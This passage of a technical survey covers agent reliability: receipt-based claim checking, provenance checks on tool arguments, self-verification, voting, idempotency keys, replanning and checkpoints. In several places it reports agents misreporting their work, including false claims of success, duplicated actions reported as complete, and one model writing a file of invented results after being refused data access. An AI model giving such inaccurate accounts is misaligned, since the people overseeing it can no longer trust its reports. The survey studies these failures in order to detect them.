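| The database leaves out an order | A valid receipt for two orders |
| `send_email` returns "ok", but the message stays in the outbox | A valid receipt for "ok" |

Basu's system has the model label each claim with its type of source, such as a direct tool result or an inference, and the receipt that supports it. Code then compares the claim with the receipt. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the labels, and the system treats responses without them as unsupported.

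Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed responses, two thirds of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never ran, 91.3% of false statements that a tool had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also flagged 4% of the clean responses. Basu reports 91% detection overall, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The planted errors were simple, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", so real errors may be harder to catch. Basu acknowledges this and adds that receipts can miss a misleading paraphrase and don't cover faulty reasoning from correct data.

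*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), a newer system, shows how hard it is to match ordinary prose to receipts. It places a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers. The program signs a receipt for each call and records whether the call succeeded, failed, never started, or crashed. A small language model then finds claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, and code looks for a successful call that matches each claim.

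On 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of 26 replies with unsupported claims. It also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies, or 38%. Seven of those 13 were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed, which is what a developer wants from an agent. The receipts helped, since the same checker was right on 77% of runs with them and 58% without them. A 12-billion-parameter language model that read the record of executed calls did about as well, at 80%, but was slower.

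Maxwell notes that a receipt records what the server returned, so if the server wrongly reports success, the receipt is false even though it is correctly signed.

### Tracing arguments back to the request

The receipt for March 2025 is valid, but it contains the wrong year, and a checker could compare that year with the user's request. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, do this before the call runs. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, requires each argument to have a source:

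$$\forall (p, v) \in a \;\; \exists\, e \in E(q, h) : \mathrm{DerivedFrom}(p, v, e)$$

Here $a$ is the set of arguments to check, each with a name $p$ and a value $v$, and $E(q, h)$ is the set of facts in the user's request $q$ and the earlier tool results $h$. Every value must follow from some fact $e$ in $E(q, h)$. If a user asks to send $30 and the agent writes $300, no fact supports the amount. The fact doesn't have to contain the exact value. If the user owes two months of rent at $850 a month, the system should accept $1,700.

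A language model judges whether a value follows from the facts. Another stage checks whether the tool suits the step. The last stage checks whether the request allows more than one reasonable action, in which case the agent should ask the user. The judging model doesn't see the proposed call in this last stage, so that it doesn't just find reasons to approve the call.

She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models as the judge. They compared it with a prompt that directly asks whether a call fits the user's request, and with a single prompt that describes all three checks:

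| | Direct question | All checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: bad runs missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: good runs interrupted | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: bad runs missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench tasks mostly involve vague requests, so the 2.1% reflects recognising ambiguity more than checking arguments. WorkBench is the better test of wrong tools and arguments, and ProvenanceGuard still missed nearly a fifth of the bad runs there. With GPT-5 as the judge, it missed more bad runs than the direct question did (7.4% against 2.3%) but interrupted far fewer successful runs (13.2% against 45.2%). Agent-SafetyBench had only 34 good runs, too few to tell whether the small rise in unnecessary interruptions is real.

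ProvenanceGuard needed an average of 3.6 model calls per run and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. It also relies on the agent's own plan to decide what each call is for. If the plan is based on a misunderstanding of the request, a call that fits the plan can pass. The two test sets didn't include the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them, which may have introduced errors.

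The system would check little in the March task. It skips tools that only read data, so a `query_orders` call could still specify 2025. It would check the email's recipient and could block an invented address, but it excludes text that the agent composes, so the body of the email could contain any revenue figure.

A developer could extend the check to queries. The user asked only for "March", so the checker would also need today's date to know which year is meant. Gurram compared arguments with the request on stored traces, and this simple check separated runs with a wrong argument from normal ones. The setup partly guaranteed that result, since the harness had inserted values chosen not to fit the request.

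### Why a planner's own review is weak evidence

Each of these checks uses a record that the planner didn't write, or at least makes the planner look at one. If the planner just rereads its answer to judge whether it's right, it has the same information and the same misunderstandings as before. Doubts about such self-correction go back to 2024 work by Huang and colleagues, where it sometimes even made reasoning worse, according to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026). The models in that work are old, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task, so the finding shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

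The best recent evidence comes from agents that can test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, repeated its commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official test. This showed whether the solution was already correct when the agent began to check it.

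In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent tested the script with an address that included a port number, the script parsed the host and port as the database's name. The agent fixed the script and tested it again.

Often the checks were less useful than that:

| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its complete solution | 99.5% |
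| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the agent's check and were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

When an agent found an error, it was usually right, but when it found none, the solution was about as likely to be wrong as right. Based on these averages, an agent detects and repairs roughly 30 of every 100 wrong solutions. Checking was still worthwhile, because accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one.

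These agents had outside evidence because the command line returned real results, but they also chose what to test. An agent that misunderstood the task can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

Training can improve this. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution, then had GLM-5.2, a stronger model, take over to check and repair it. They trained the smaller model only on the checking and repair. This raised the success of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 points on the same benchmark, 4 to 9 points more than training on GLM-5.2's complete runs did. The method probably helped because the training examples covered the kinds of mistakes the smaller models make.

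Having a second model review the same material doesn't solve the problem. Advani gave five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was true even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, so the conversations contained usable clues.

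Agents are more likely to miss a wrong tool result when it looks plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The paper recommends that agents report what they checked and where, separately from how confident they are.

An independent check can instead read the source directly. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of one company's production agent, describes a system that reads finished work back through separate code and recomputes the results. Its experiments suggest that a model judging its own output does worse than an independent observer, even when both have such evidence. In the shop, a separate program could check the mail server's log for the message to the accountant and find that it was still in the outbox after `send_email` had returned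 "ok".

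## Splitting plans into steps that can be checked and repeated

Before it runs anything, a harness can ask the planner for the `query_orders` call three times and then run the version that comes up at least twice. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. Under the compounding formula, this moves the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. Three times as many calls allow a plan more than 30 times as long. The real gain could be slightly larger, because two wrong calls win the vote only if they are wrong in the same way.

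### When every attempt makes the same mistake

If the schema describes `status` badly, all three attempts may write "completed", and the vote confirms the error. The table keeps the error rate at 1% but varies the share of errors that all three attempts have in common:

| Share of errors in common | Wrong majority | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 2,300 steps |
| 10% | 0.12% | 560 steps |
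| 50% | 0.51% | 136 steps |
| All | 1% | 69 steps |

Asking different models doesn't necessarily help. In the *SilentProbe* experiment, twelve models from eight families failed in all 88 attempts to guess a service's hidden department names, so no vote among them could have found the right name.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models without tools, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

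*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) converts this overlap into an effective number of independent voters. For $n$ voters whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Adding more voters can't raise that number above $1/\rho$ (*Odds Law*, 2026).

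Mistakes in planning a tool call may overlap less than mistakes in predicting share prices. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in rough numerical estimates, the random variation between one model's repeated answers was almost uncorrelated, but different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65. Repetition can therefore remove random errors but not misconceptions.

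### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for repetition is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4.1-mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making every move correctly. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

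Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns a move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call. The context omits the rest of the history, so it doesn't grow and has no old mistakes for the model to imitate.

For each move, the harness collects answers until one is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If an attempt is right with probability $p$ and all wrong attempts agree, which is the worst case, the chance of choosing the right answer is

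$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is $p_{\text{step}}^s$. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The harness also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

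The method needs at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, though few moves needed many more than three. If $c$ is the cost of a call and $v$ the share of answers the harness keeps, the expected cost is approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{v(2p-1)}$$

A cheap model that makes a few more errors can therefore cost less overall than a better one. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1-mini would be much cheaper for this task than o3-mini, which made fewer errors. Asking for several moves in each call would quickly raise the cost, because a vote counts only if every move in the sequence is right, which becomes less likely with each added move.

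The errors were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 random positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. But with lenient rules for accepting answers, the full run had far more moves whose first two votes were both wrong than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move treat the first disk listed as the top one. This mistake is much like misreading a tool schema. If most attempts had made it, the vote would have chosen the wrong move.

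The puzzle also leaves out most of what makes planning hard, because the prompt supplies the procedure and the position contains everything the model needs. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model split multiplication problems into parts and vote on the split as well. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning, but there are well-known ways to divide a multiplication problem.

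### Repeating steps that change something

Voting on the text of a call is safe because the harness runs only the winner. Running a call three times is harmless for `query_orders`, but doing the same with the email call would send the accountant three emails. Repetition also doesn't help if the database leaves out the same order every time, because all three attempts will get the same incomplete total of $2,000.

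A single `send_email` call can also lead to two emails. If the call times out, the planner doesn't know whether the message went out. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with simulated services for billing, email and similar jobs, and told the agents to perform each action exactly once. The table shows how often six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action after a fault:

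| What happened to the call | Action duplicated |
|---|---|
| It ran, but the response got lost | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It timed out and ran 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked the service's records before trying again. This prevents a duplicate if the action has already happened, but if the first call is still on its way, the records don't show it yet and the retry repeats the action. Across all the models, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

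The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a call. The service performs the action only once per label, however often the call arrives. When Li let every tool accept these keys, the duplicate rate for four models fell from 61% to 9% for late calls and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. None of the 432 retries of late calls that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that left the key off the first call or changed it for the retry.

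Waiting before checking also works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking brought the share of runs with no missing or duplicate action to 84%, compared with 94% when the harness attached keys automatically. In a broader set of tests, automatic retries without keys lowered that share from 72% to 50%, so the shop's developer should turn off automatic retries for `send_email` unless the mail service accepts keys.

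### Planning each step or planning everything first

Splitting a plan into small steps doesn't require the model to choose each step separately. Otani and colleagues, who found neither whole plans nor step-by-step planning consistently more accurate, tested both on about 3,000 questions, with three runs per question. The table adds four comparisons to those described earlier:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, whole plan | Input tokens, step by step |
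|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| KQA Pro, Gemini-3-Flash | 90.8% | 87.0% | 16,409 | 77,867 |
| GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57.2% | 60.4% | 22,017 | 31,737 |

KQA Pro and GraphQ use structured databases, and HotpotQA uses Wikipedia text. Both kinds of planning became less accurate as questions needed longer chains of calls or more parallel branches, and neither was consistently better at handling these questions.

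The savings from whole plans were largest on KQA Pro, where the harness has to send the model 27 tool schemas at every step, and smallest on HotpotQA, which has two. But GPT-4.1-mini wrote about five times as many output tokens with whole plans on HotpotQA.

Whether step-by-step planning coped better with unreliable tools than whole plans did depended on the model. When the search tool could use only its top result, Gemini-3-Flash lost 19.0 points step by step and 6.5 with whole plans. In the step-by-step runs, it repeated an identical call on 66.9% of questions. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, lost 6.7 points with whole plans and gained 1.4 step by step.

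Whole plans suit tasks like the March report, where the developer knows the four calls in advance and placeholders can stand for the unknown values. Step-by-step planning makes more sense when the agent must read one result before deciding what to look for next. Both approaches need a way to detect when a step has gone wrong.

### Replanning after a tool fails

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents react when a step in the plan fails. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. Each task runs once normally and once with each of four faults.

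A visible fault returns an error, while a hidden one returns a wrong value in a valid format, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault disappears on a retry. After a permanent one, the agent has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the problem. The table shows success for two of the nine models, with and without a prompt that warns of tool failures and describes how to recover:

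| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | n/a | 71.3% | n/a |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Hidden faults nearly always ruined the task, but telling the model in the prompt to expect failures helped a great deal. Zhu and colleagues used this warning only in runs with a fault, so their results don't show whether it also makes models distrust good data. A similar warning had that effect on Llama-3.1-8B in experiments by Varlamov and colleagues.

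Agents recovered best when a failed tool had a simple substitute. They did worse when it had none or when they had to choose among many routes in a longer plan. Developers can make replanning easier by providing a second tool for important steps.

Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher on normal tasks, but a rate of recovery from faults only 4.9 points higher. The models come from different developers, so size may not be the only cause.

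### Checkpoints and reversible steps

A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which the harness can return if a later step fails. It is most useful after a check, since otherwise the harness may save an error. For the March report, a developer could set up these checks:

| Step | Check before the next step | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| `query_orders` | Compare the number of orders with a separate count | Query again |
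| `add_numbers` | Recompute the sum in code | Repeat the addition |
| `convert_currency` | Recompute the amount from the day's exchange rate | Repeat the conversion |
| `send_email` | Save the message as a draft for the owner to approve | Correct or delete the draft |

With 99% step accuracy and no checks, the chance of getting all twelve monthly reports right was 62%. If a check detects every wrong report and the planner redoes each one once, the chance rises to 98%. If the check misses half of the wrong reports, the chance rises only to 78%. Both figures again assume that the second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

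If the saved values are correct, starting fresh from a checkpoint may also lower the error rate, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiments.

Returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo effects elsewhere. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between reverting an agent's stored information, reversing a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any kind of rollback, and undoing outside effects is the rarest kind.

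Restoring a checkpoint can cause damage, because an agent restored to a state saved before a payment may pay again. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in *ACRFence* (2026) ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security analysis that demonstrated a double payment. The harness therefore needs to record, outside the checkpoint, which actions have already taken effect.

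Some systems record a compensating action for each change, such as a refund for a charge. This is better than nothing, but under Li's test a refunded double charge still counts as a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice. Saving an email as a draft is safer than sending it and having to apologize if it is wrong.

### Removing old errors from the context

A restored agent also needs a record of why its last attempt failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that requires a reason and returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

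Deleting the failed attempt without leaving such a note can backfire. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters). When the context contained a failed call and its error message, the probability that the models chose that call again from four candidates rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the models seem to repeat the call more because its text is in the context than because they misunderstand the error.

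Deleting a failed call from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and didn't improve task success. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the same context produced the same mistake. Replacing the call with a short description, such as "attempt 1 failed: badly formatted date", removed 76% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce repetition.

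This seems to contradict Yang (2026), which, according to Gumaan, found higher error rates after failed attempts and recommended restarting with a clean context. The two findings are compatible if they involve different kinds of errors. A fresh attempt can fix a random slip, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi, but a systematic mistake will probably come back unless the new context contains information about it.

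Larger models can have the opposite problem and give up too soon. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Of the first six models tested, five retried after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. A note describing the error and the right response helped most of them, but the effect depended on where the note was placed. When the harness deleted the failed call and added the note to an earlier message, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% when the harness changed nothing. When the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

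In the synthetic tests, keeping or deleting the call made almost no difference on average for models other than the two Llama models with this problem. In histories from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B produced the correct next action 57.8% of the time when the call was kept and 45.6% when it was deleted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no clear difference.

Woo and colleagues then combined automatic error detection with the version that keeps the call. On ToolMaze tasks with visible faults, the combined system raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark of 24 longer tasks.

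In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, Qwen3-32B reported the problem in three of its six runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other three.
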